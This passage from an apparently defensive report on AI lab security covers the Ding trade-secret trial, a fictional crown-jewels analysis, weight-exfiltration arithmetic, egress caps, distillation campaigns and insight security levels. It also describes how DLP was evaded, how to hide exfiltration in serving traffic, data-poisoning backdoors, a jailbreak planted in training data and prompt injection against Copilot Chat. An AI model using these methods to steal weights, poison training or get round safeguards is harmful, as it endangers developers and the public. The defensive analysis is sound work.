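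Software has classified documents accurately in laboratory tests. Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, in a 2011 study from HP Labs, trained a text classifier on confidential documents that WikiLeaks and other sites had published. It missed fewer than 3% of the secret documents, and fewer than 1% of its alarms were false. But the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare secrets are among the files the classifier checks. A classifier might catch 97% of secret files and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of the 100,000 files leaving a company each day are secret, it would flag 97 of them along with 999 harmless files. About ten in eleven alarms would be false, and the security team may soon stop reading them carefully.

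The most important question is whether labelling reduces theft, but there seems to be no published study that compares losses at similar companies with and without it. Such a study would be hard to do because companies often don't discover thefts, those with good monitoring discover more of them, and victims rarely publish details. The most detailed public evidence about an AI company comes from a criminal trial.

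### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres, and his job allowed him to read confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from May 2022 he copied material from those documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

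By spring 2023 he had moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to government figures reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, which described the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built around graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Model weights weren't among the trade secrets in the charges.

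The indictment describes many controls at Google, including guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, confidentiality agreements, training, logs of employees' file transfers, and a DLP system that monitored data leaving the network. Another system compared the locations of an employee's badge and internet connection. Prosecutors said Google gave access to the stolen secrets only to staff whose work required it.

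Copying and pasting got the files past the DLP system. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' identifiers and the names of internal folders, which the monitoring software used to recognise company documents, The Wire China reported. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also recorded six million events a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would have produced 600 false alarms daily.

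The location check failed too. In December 2023, an intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices on three days while Ding was in China raising money. The IP address of Ding's laptop should have exposed the trick, but Google didn't notice that it conflicted with the badge records. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office, which would have made badge records less useful for spotting a thief.

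Google did notice one upload, on 2 December, when Ding sent 66 files to another personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied that he was leaving, signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's information, and said nothing about the earlier uploads. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The same search on 8 December would presumably have found them, because they were already in the logs.

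Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That is a fair judgement of how Google handled the December interview, when it relied on a suspect's word. It is harsher than the evidence supports for Google's failure to catch the original uploads, because Ding had permission to read the files and his copies no longer carried the signs that Google's software checked for.

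A system enforcing the Bell-LaPadula rules would probably have blocked the uploads. It would have applied the level of the documents Ding was reading to the Notes application and everything he saved in it, whether or not the text still named its author. Uploading those notes to a personal account would then have counted as writing to a lower level, which the rules forbid. But the same restriction would have applied to Google's other engineers whenever they opened a confidential design, and Ding could still have photographed his screen.

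### The labels on trial

Ding's lawyers attacked Google's classification scheme because a document can't be a trade secret unless its owner has reasonably protected it. They told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the rating system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said that some material, including a cartoon, didn't deserve its "Confidential" label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

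The defence's figure for access is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that Google limited the secrets to relevant staff. But in January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all seven counts of trade secret theft, one for each category of secret, and on seven counts of economic espionage. It must therefore have found Google's measures reasonable for at least some documents in every category. This suggests that an imperfect scheme can satisfy a jury when the company also has agreements, training and monitoring, though the defence lawyers could use every mislabelled file to argue that the protection was inadequate.

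The defence also argued that Ding had never used, sold or passed on the documents, and an expert witness for him doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors said the documents would have let him skip much of a design process that took Google more than ten years. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked him to brief its engineers on Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, but not a person's knowledge once they had left the job. American law lets people take their general skills to a new employer, but courts in several states have held that a trade secret remains one even when an employee takes it only in memory.

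Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding a new trial in June 2026, finding "overwhelming evidence" that he had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven convictions for trade secret theft stand.

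On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (Mint) puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

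## What do these methods find when applied to an AI developer?

After Linwei Ding copied documents from Google, the company still had all of them, so an analyst looking only for things that had stopped working would have found nothing wrong. Crown jewels analysis looks for that kind of failure, which makes an AI developer a hard test for the method. No frontier developer appears to have published a crown jewels analysis of its own systems, so this section uses a fictional company, Northmoor.

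Northmoor sells access to one AI model, which runs in three data centres, and is training a successor. Its three missions are to train the successor, to serve the current model to customers, and to stop criminals and hostile states from using its models for such things as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. The scores are illustrative and use MITRE's default values and the same weighting rule as the power utility example.

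### The map with two missions

A first workshop might well list only training and serving, since these are the staff's daily work. Suppose the managers judge them equally important and give each a weight of 0.5. The experts then score three tasks.

| Task | Score for training (0.5) | Score for serving (0.5) | Weight of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run training jobs | 95 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Prepare training data | 70 | 0 | 35 |
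| Answer customers' requests | 0 | 95 | 47.5 |

Preparing data scores 70 because the company could still train on data it had prepared earlier. Six functions support these tasks.

| Function | Run jobs (47.5) | Prepare data (35) | Answer requests (47.5) | Weight of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check identities | 95 | 95 | 95 | 12,350 |
| Assign work to chips | 95 | 30 | 70 | 8,888 |
| Save and restore training checkpoints | 95 | 0 | 0 | 4,513 |
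| Route requests to servers | 0 | 0 | 95 | 4,513 |
| Load the released model | 0 | 0 | 70 | 3,325 |
| Filter training data | 0 | 95 | 0 | 3,325 |

Saving checkpoints scores 95 because chips fail during a long training run. Loading the released model scores 70 because servers that are already running hold the model in memory, but a server that crashes can't restart without loading it again. Identity checks score 95 throughout because every person and program at Northmoor has to prove its identity before using anything else.

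Each function depends entirely on one system (a score of 95). The storage system supports two functions, because it holds both the training checkpoints and the released model. Loading the model also uses the released weights, and Northmoor keeps a copy of them in each data centre. Losing any one copy scores 30, because the storage system can supply another.

The identity service ranks first, with 31% of the total weight. The cluster scheduler, which assigns work to chips, gets 22% and the storage system 20%. The gateway that routes requests gets 11% and the data filter 8%. Each copy of the released model weights gets less than 3%.

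The failure simulation identifies the top four systems. Without the identity service, both missions fail. Without the scheduler or the storage system, training fails, and without the gateway, customers get no answers. If the data filter fails, training suffers but continues. Losing one copy of the weights has no effect that customers notice.

### Theft without loss

If an intruder copies the released weights instead of deleting them, the servers can still load the model, the gateway still routes requests and the training run continues. The theft therefore scores zero on every dependency and zero overall, as would the theft of every checkpoint Northmoor has ever saved. Managers who followed this ranking would strengthen the identity service and the scheduler, and might pay for a fourth copy of the weights.

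Theft of the weights does not hurt the second mission as the map states it, because the objective is to serve the model and Northmoor can do that as well as before. Theft could reduce revenue, since a rival with the weights could offer the same model more cheaply. Rewording the objective as "earn money from the current model" would give theft a score, but only for lost sales. An intelligence agency's secret use of the weights would still score as no damage.

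US weapons programmes face the same gap and fill it with a separate list. Slides from 2022 by OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon office for research and engineering, name three things to protect: information, technology that gives American forces an advantage, and components critical to the mission. Each has its own measures, such as classification for information and export controls for technology. In an earlier tutorial, DoD (2013) assigned the analyses to different groups. Technologists and system engineers identify leading-edge technology, under the motto "Keep secret stuff in", while system engineers and logisticians run the criticality analysis on components.

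The Pentagon calls the technology critical program information. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, describes it as capabilities that are necessary for American technological superiority and need protection from reverse engineering. The Department of Defense set the policy in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), which it has since amended.

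Northmoor could copy this arrangement and keep its secrets on a second list. That would be less work than extending the map, and people who understand the technology would write the list. But a separate list doesn't show which systems matter to both kinds of protection, and for an AI developer those turn out to be the most important systems.

### Adding the third mission

Suppose the managers instead add the third mission to the map and judge all three equally important, at one-third each. The third mission needs two new tasks. Confining the weights scores 95, because whoever steals a copy keeps the capability permanently. Blocking dangerous requests from customers scores 70, because staff can close the accounts they catch making such requests.

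The experts add one function for confinement, keeping stored weights unreadable to outsiders, and one for blocking dangerous requests, recognising them. They score both at 95. They also rescore the old functions. Confinement depends entirely on identity checks, since an intruder who can pass as an engineer can read what the engineer reads. Blocking dangerous requests depends on them only a little (30). The scheduler scores 70 for confinement because it decides which programs run on the machines that hold the weights, so an intruder who altered it could run one there.

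The map should also include the laptop on which a Northmoor researcher has saved a checkpoint for an experiment. The laptop didn't appear before because neither training nor serving depends on it. Confinement of the weights does depend on it, so the laptop, the storage system and each copy of the released weights all score 95 for keeping weights unreadable.

| Asset | Weight with two missions | Weight with three missions | Crown jewel? |
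|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | 31% | 24% | Both times |
| Storage system | 20% | 17% | Both times |
| Cluster scheduler | 22% | 16% | Both times |
| Each of three copies of the released weights | 3% | 7% | Only with the third mission |
| Request gateway | 11% | 6% | Both times |
| Researcher's laptop | 0% | 6% | Only with the third mission |
| Data filter | 8% | 4% | No |
| Filter for dangerous requests | Not on the map | 4% | No |

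Each copy of the weights now outranks the gateway that brings in Northmoor's revenue, and the laptop ranks equal to the gateway. The simulation marks the copies and the laptop as crown jewels, because an outsider who obtains any of them has the capability even if everything else still works. This stretches MITRE's definition slightly. Kertzner and colleagues define a crown jewel as a device, although MITRE (2021) includes software and data in its version for hospitals. A file that an outsider can read has arguably failed to perform as intended, but the workshop participants have to agree to treat it that way.

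The third mission also makes spare copies a liability, because a fourth copy, which looked sensible with only two missions, would be another crown jewel.

How heavily the managers weight the mission matters less than whether they list it. If they judged it only one-eighth as important as each of the others, a copy of the weights would score less than half as high as the data filter. The simulation would still mark the copy as a crown jewel, because it doesn't use the managers' weighting. If a company leaves the mission off its list, theft can't make any of its listed objectives fail.

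### Deleted weights and stolen weights

A business impact analysis of the same company has to estimate the cost of each loss. For deletion, the main recovery cost is training the model again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which put the computing cost of the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is a poor guide to the cost of building such a model from nothing. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million figure is a better guide to the cost of recovering from deletion, because a developer that loses its weights still knows how to train the model.

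Suppose Northmoor's model cost the same to train, at $100,000 a day for 56 days, and earns $1 million a day from customers.

| Event | What staff must do | Time to recover | Computing cost | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of one copy of the released weights | Fetch another copy | Hours | Negligible | None |
| Deletion of the newest checkpoint in the current run | Resume from one a day older | 1 day | $100,000 | None |
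| Deletion of every copy and checkpoint of the released model | Train it again | 56 days | $5.6 million | $56 million |
| Theft of one copy | Nothing | None | None | None at first |

If the directors will accept a loss of at most $20 million, the service can be down for 20 days. Retraining takes 56 days, so Northmoor has to keep backups, ideally somewhere an intruder in the main network can't reach. If retraining cost the nearly $200 million that RAND cites for Google's Gemini Ultra, that alone would be almost ten times the directors' limit, while backups would cost very little by comparison.

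As with the wholesaler's discount file, recovery targets are no use for theft. A planner who ranked these events by recovery cost would put theft of the finished model below the loss of one day's checkpoint. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Analysts following Quinn and colleagues would do better, because they would score the weights separately for criticality and sensitivity. To estimate the harm from disclosure, they might assume that a rival uses the stolen weights to take a tenth of Northmoor's customers, costing Northmoor $100,000 a day until its next model comes out 200 days later. Northmoor would lose $20 million, so even this extended analysis puts theft well below complete deletion, which would cost nearly $62 million.

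Northmoor's loss also depends on what the thief does with the copy. A rival that sells the stolen model cuts into Northmoor's revenue and risks being caught. A state agency that keeps the model for its own hackers takes no customers, and Northmoor may never learn of the theft. The company's accounts would therefore show the smallest loss from the kind of thief that RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop.

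### Harm outside the company's accounts

If the thief used the stolen model to break into hospitals and banks, and the attacks cost them $500 million, that loss would stay out of the company's register unless the victims sued or the press blamed the company. The same is true of the harm to the medicines wholesaler's patients.

A company that leaks its customers' records can expect to be held liable for some of the harm, because the customers know who held their data. The hospitals and banks may never find out which model the attackers used or where they got it. Liability will therefore do less to correct Northmoor's estimate than it would for a company that held patient records.

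Heather Frase, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the risks of ordinary open-source software fall mostly on the people who install it. Published model weights, she said, mainly endanger people whom users deliberately target, for example by faking their images or voices to steal their identities. Stolen weights create the same danger.

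As with the wholesaler, the remedy is to add a fourth heading for harm to others. Theft then costs $520 million, by far the largest loss in the table. The $500 million for harm to others is also the table's least reliable number, because it depends on who steals the model and what the model can do, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from AI models as a nascent field. A broad grade such as FIPS 199's "high" would imply less precision and still rank theft above deletion.

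Adding the heading and adding the third mission are the same decision, and the company has to make it itself whichever method it uses. At least one developer has said that it counts outside harm. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file holding Claude's weights. He said Anthropic worried less about its intellectual property than about the technology reaching irresponsible people. The interview suggests that security staff had the third mission in mind, but it doesn't show how the company would weigh that concern against revenue.

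Others quoted in the same article doubted that the mission was worth much. A policy brief from Stanford University argued that there was little evidence of how much risk openly available models added beyond that of existing technology. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry about leaks because people already knew how to train such models. If they were right, Northmoor could drop the third mission and go back to its first ranking. But these arguments concerned the models of 2023, and Clinton agreed that the open models of the time didn't pose the biggest risks.

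The importance of the third mission therefore depends on the model. RAND limits its recommendations to models whose weights are critical to secure, and sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model once its developer has published it. Northmoor would have to score the mission again for each model it trains, and a company that publishes all its weights could leave the mission out.

### What experts put on the list

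Northmoor's final map had eight crown jewels, three of which were copies of the weights. RAND's 2024 report focuses on weights alone, partly because a thief who has them avoids the cost of producing them. Sella Nevo, who led the work, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that this was why his team decided "to at least start there".

The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than other assets. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Weights are enormous, which makes copying easier to notice, and most staff can do their work through an interface that returns the model's outputs without letting anyone read the whole file. RAND's choice is thus partly a judgement about where security spending will work, and it doesn't imply that losing the other assets would do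 less harm.

RAND also limited the report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledged that integrity, availability, and the secrecy of code, data and architecture matter too, but left them to others. Its cost figures are for models from 2023 and are now old.

Later work has filled in some of what RAND left out. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay about espionage against AI companies, names two key assets, model weights and algorithmic secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes security for algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than security for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their 2026 security levels for insights on the levels for weights, and warned that organisations might not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels".

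In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) respond to the omission of tampering by arguing that integrity gets too little attention. In their view, companies already have a reason to protect availability, because they lose revenue during outages, and RAND's framework covers secrecy. They saw no equivalent for integrity, although an attacker who alters the training data or the systems that handle it could plant hidden behaviour in the model. They give the example of Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text created a weakness that let users bypass the safety restrictions of DeepSeek's R1 model.

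*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of requirements for RAND's top security level, has the widest list of assets to protect. The list starts with covered models, which are those past a capability threshold at which the developer says the strictest protection applies. It also includes research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable, inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model, and outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

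| Source | Assets on the list | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Model weights | Theft |
| Situational Awareness | Weights, algorithmic secrets | Theft |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Algorithmic insights | Theft and leaks |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Weights, training data, training and serving infrastructure | Tampering |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Covered models, research and software, inputs, outputs | Theft, tampering and outage |

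These lists match different parts of Northmoor's map. The first three assume the third mission, while Banerjee and Aarne cover tampering that could undermine any of the missions. Thiergart and colleagues come closest to using all three missions. They argue that as AI systems take over more of the research, a model's economic value will come more from its work inside the company and less from serving customers. Northmoor would then give training more weight than serving, which would move the gateway down its list.

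### Is the answer too obvious?

Anyone in the industry could name an AI developer's weights and main research secrets without weeks of workshops. MITRE accepts that organisations already know many of their crown jewels, but elsewhere it credits the method with finding dependencies "too subtle for less rigorous methods to detect". MITRE promotes the method, so this claim is not independent.

The sceptic is right about the weights themselves. Northmoor's first map ranked them last, and they rose only after someone added a mission with theft in mind, so the analysis didn't discover that losing them would be dangerous. It is useful for finding what the safety of the weights depends on.

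The identity service ranked first with both two and three missions, but none of the five lists includes it as an asset. The controls that RAND and Thiergart et al. recommend do cover logins and keys, so a company that followed them wouldn't ignore the service. But a manager who worked only from a list of weights, code and research might well leave the identity service to an ordinary IT team with an ordinary budget.

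The researcher's laptop is a more surprising result, but real companies have had the same problem. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to decline. A list that says "model weights" is correct but doesn't help find these copies. An analyst who asks where confinement could fail has to look for them.

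Outside companies can be crown jewels too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a third-party contractor's access. The report is about use of the model and doesn't establish that anyone copied its weights, so protecting the weights file well wouldn't have prevented the incident. Northmoor's map would show this weakness only if somebody in the workshop pointed out that blocking dangerous requests depends on knowing who holds accounts, including accounts at suppliers. The same article describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly learned about OpenAI's technology by getting into its internal messaging system, which few people would call a crown jewel.

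The map was wrong about the data filter. The experts didn't make it a crown jewel because they imagined it breaking down, in which case Northmoor would train on older data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a worse outcome in a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, study a developer's data filter to learn what gets past it, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that the filter will miss. The filter and the training run normally, but the finished model writes software with hidden weaknesses.

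Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which the attack needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. If Northmoor's experts had considered this, they would probably have judged that poisoned data makes the training mission fail, and scored data preparation 95 instead of 70. The filter would then have become a crown jewel, and Northmoor would have had a reason to keep its rules secret as well as to keep it running.

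## Do the size and copyability of AI assets change what must be protected?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the owner's copy in place, but still has to get a very large file out of the network. The size of the weights therefore helps a developer protect them. It doesn't help protect training techniques, since a thief may only have to remember a paragraph to steal one. A rival can also learn a good deal from a model without stealing its weights or the techniques used to train it.

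### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes that store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time to move it is:

transfer time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

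Compressing the weights shortens the transfer. Ordinary file compression usually saves little, because it works by removing repetition and weights contain little of it. Quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, saves much more. Going from one byte per parameter to half a byte halves the file size and the transfer time. The model's answers may get somewhat worse, but a thief might accept that to finish the transfer sooner.

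The table compares weights with smaller secrets, assuming 40 bytes for each line of code.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 185 days | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| Weights at one byte | 1 TB | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Weights at half a byte | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
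| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 16 seconds | Under a second | Under a second |
| One technique, in a paragraph | 1 KB | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

### Capping outgoing traffic

The third column shows why a developer might limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabit a second, a thief needs about three months to move a one-terabyte file, so the security team has that long to notice.

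Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 security measures, many of which followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights. The traffic caps were more specific to AI. Monitoring software looks for unusual outgoing volume and can block it, and Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult even for an intruder who controlled much of its network. To do this work, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

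Anthropic called the caps "preliminary" in its announcement, and the version on its website still includes that word. The word describes the caps at launch, so it is poor evidence of how tight they are now. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. In its fuller report, Anthropic presented the caps and its other security measures as protection against non-state attackers, a lower bar than protection against the intelligence agencies in RAND's top two classes.

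A developer can't set the cap near zero everywhere, because customers need their answers. Suppose that Northmoor, the fictional developer, sends out 1,000 answers a second, averaging 3,000 bytes each. That is 24 megabits a second, so its answers add up to the size of its weights file every four days. Northmoor could set a very low cap on the storage system, which has no reason to send anything to the internet, and a higher one on the gateway that serves customers. A thief who hid the file in the gateway's traffic and kept to 1% of the normal volume would need more than a year to copy it out.

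The cap must also cover the whole network. If it applied separately to each machine, an intruder who controlled 50 of them could send a fiftieth of the file from each and finish in under two days. Developers also need controls on removable storage and access to the machines, because a traffic cap can't stop an employee from walking out with a disk drive.

### One file on many machines

A server needs the model in memory to answer requests, so a developer can't keep the model only in locked storage. A large developer also runs many servers. If Northmoor had 500 groups of chips in each of its three data centres, and each group loaded the whole model, it would have 1,500 working copies besides the stored ones.

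Those copies also have to move quickly. At one megabit a second, it would take three months to send the model to a new data centre or reload it onto a crashed server. Northmoor therefore needs fast links between its storage and its servers and between its data centres. It can apply the tight cap only at the boundary around this network, which expands with each new site.

Some of the machines may belong to another company, since Anthropic also offers Claude through outside cloud platforms. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post is an argument about the wording of a promise and doesn't show that anyone at those companies tried to take weights. But it identifies a limit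 of traffic caps, which a developer can't rely on to stop someone who controls the building and the network equipment. A crown jewels map would show the cloud provider as an asset on which confinement of the weights depends.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining the file, by training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but it becomes a form of copying when a competitor collects the answers against the owner's terms.

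According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported larger campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The September counts below come from press coverage of that report, Alibaba's from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Moonshot's from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

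| Developer accused | Disclosed | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

Alibaba's alleged campaign produced more than nine times the February total with about a seventh of the accounts, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the scale of copying. At its peak, the campaign averaged more than 800 exchanges per account per day, which is a lot for a person but not for a business that has connected its software to Claude.

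Traffic caps would have missed the February campaigns. If each answer was 6,000 bytes, or about 1,000 words, the answers totaled 96 gigabytes, about a tenth of a one-terabyte weights file. Each account would have received about four megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph, and the service exists to send answers to customers.

Defenders instead have to look at what customers ask. Anthropic describes prompts that seemed harmless on their own but arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different forms, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful training material. Anthropic responded by using software to detect such patterns, tightening checks on the kinds of account fraudsters used most, and sharing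 information with other developers. Customer identity checks would therefore protect the capabilities of Northmoor's model as well as keep out dangerous users.

A competitor that copies a model through its answers can also keep up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Free Press Journal, Moonshot passed its own customers' live requests to Claude, presented the replies as its own and trained on them. It relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days.

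Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and it uses the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Its February account doesn't measure how much the rivals' models improved. Other American developers have made similar complaints. In a February letter, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American developers' work, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) also cited a disclosure that Google published on the day of OpenAI's letter.

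Distillation produces an imitation, which the rival still has to train. In a separate attack, model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have used this method to recover one component of some OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which links words to the numbers a model works with. RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether the method could recover much more.

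### RAND's study of insights

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models, don't come in large files that would slow a thief down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on protecting them in July 2026, but most of its expert evidence comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, half of them remotely, after completing worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well each defence would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

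The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary. An attacker's score shows how many experts thought an attack feasible, not how often it would succeed. Readers can't easily check the scores because the appendix the report refers them to describes something else.

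The panel had much more expertise in security than in AI research. Four participants were security engineers, four led security teams, three specialised in attacks through people and three in hardware. Only one is listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel was therefore well placed to judge how secrets leak, but less so to judge how much the defences would slow research.

### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

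Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in nine groups. Thirty-eight carry over from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws secrets out through apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
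- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights when it meets a trigger

Most of these routes would be nearly useless for stealing weights. A terabyte of numbers is too much to photograph from across the street, but one photograph of a whiteboard may capture a whole technique. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which went undiscovered until 1952. A device like that would capture very little data by modern standards, but it could pick up what was said in a research meeting.

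The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, tricking staff, former employees and tampered open-source software. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

Another, less familiar risk is that a coding assistant with access to a developer's entire codebase may suggest a restricted method to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file that contains it. In 2025 researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a commercial assistant, reveal source code and passwords from private projects.

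### Which insights are hard to protect

Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks. The examples of medium and location are illustrative.

| Property | Easier to protect | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | A small team uses it | Engineers across the company need it |
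| Medium and location | One restricted code store | Code, slides, chat messages and several people's memories |
| Observability | A training trick that leaves no sign in the product | A feature that outsiders can recognise from the model's behaviour |

How much a thief gains also depends on the insight's transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it, which may be weeks or years.

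Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh every part of a text against every other part, is among the most valuable insights, but participants said such an idea could leak in a casual conversation at a party. With weights, the most valuable file is also among the largest, and its size gives the developer some protection without extra work.

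### Five levels, and where classification starts

The five insight security levels build on one another, like RAND's levels for weights. Each also assumes that the developer already protects the weights to a suitable level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company. One team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data so that her team can decide what to collect next.

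| Level | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary security, such as two-step logins and monitoring of laptops | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Informal need to know, access by role, proper exit procedures | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Formal classification, compartments with codewords, no personal devices | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the recipe, and software logs the transfer |
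| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person approval, limits on travel | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy |
| 5 | Separate buildings and suppliers, vetted staff, no remote work | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device |

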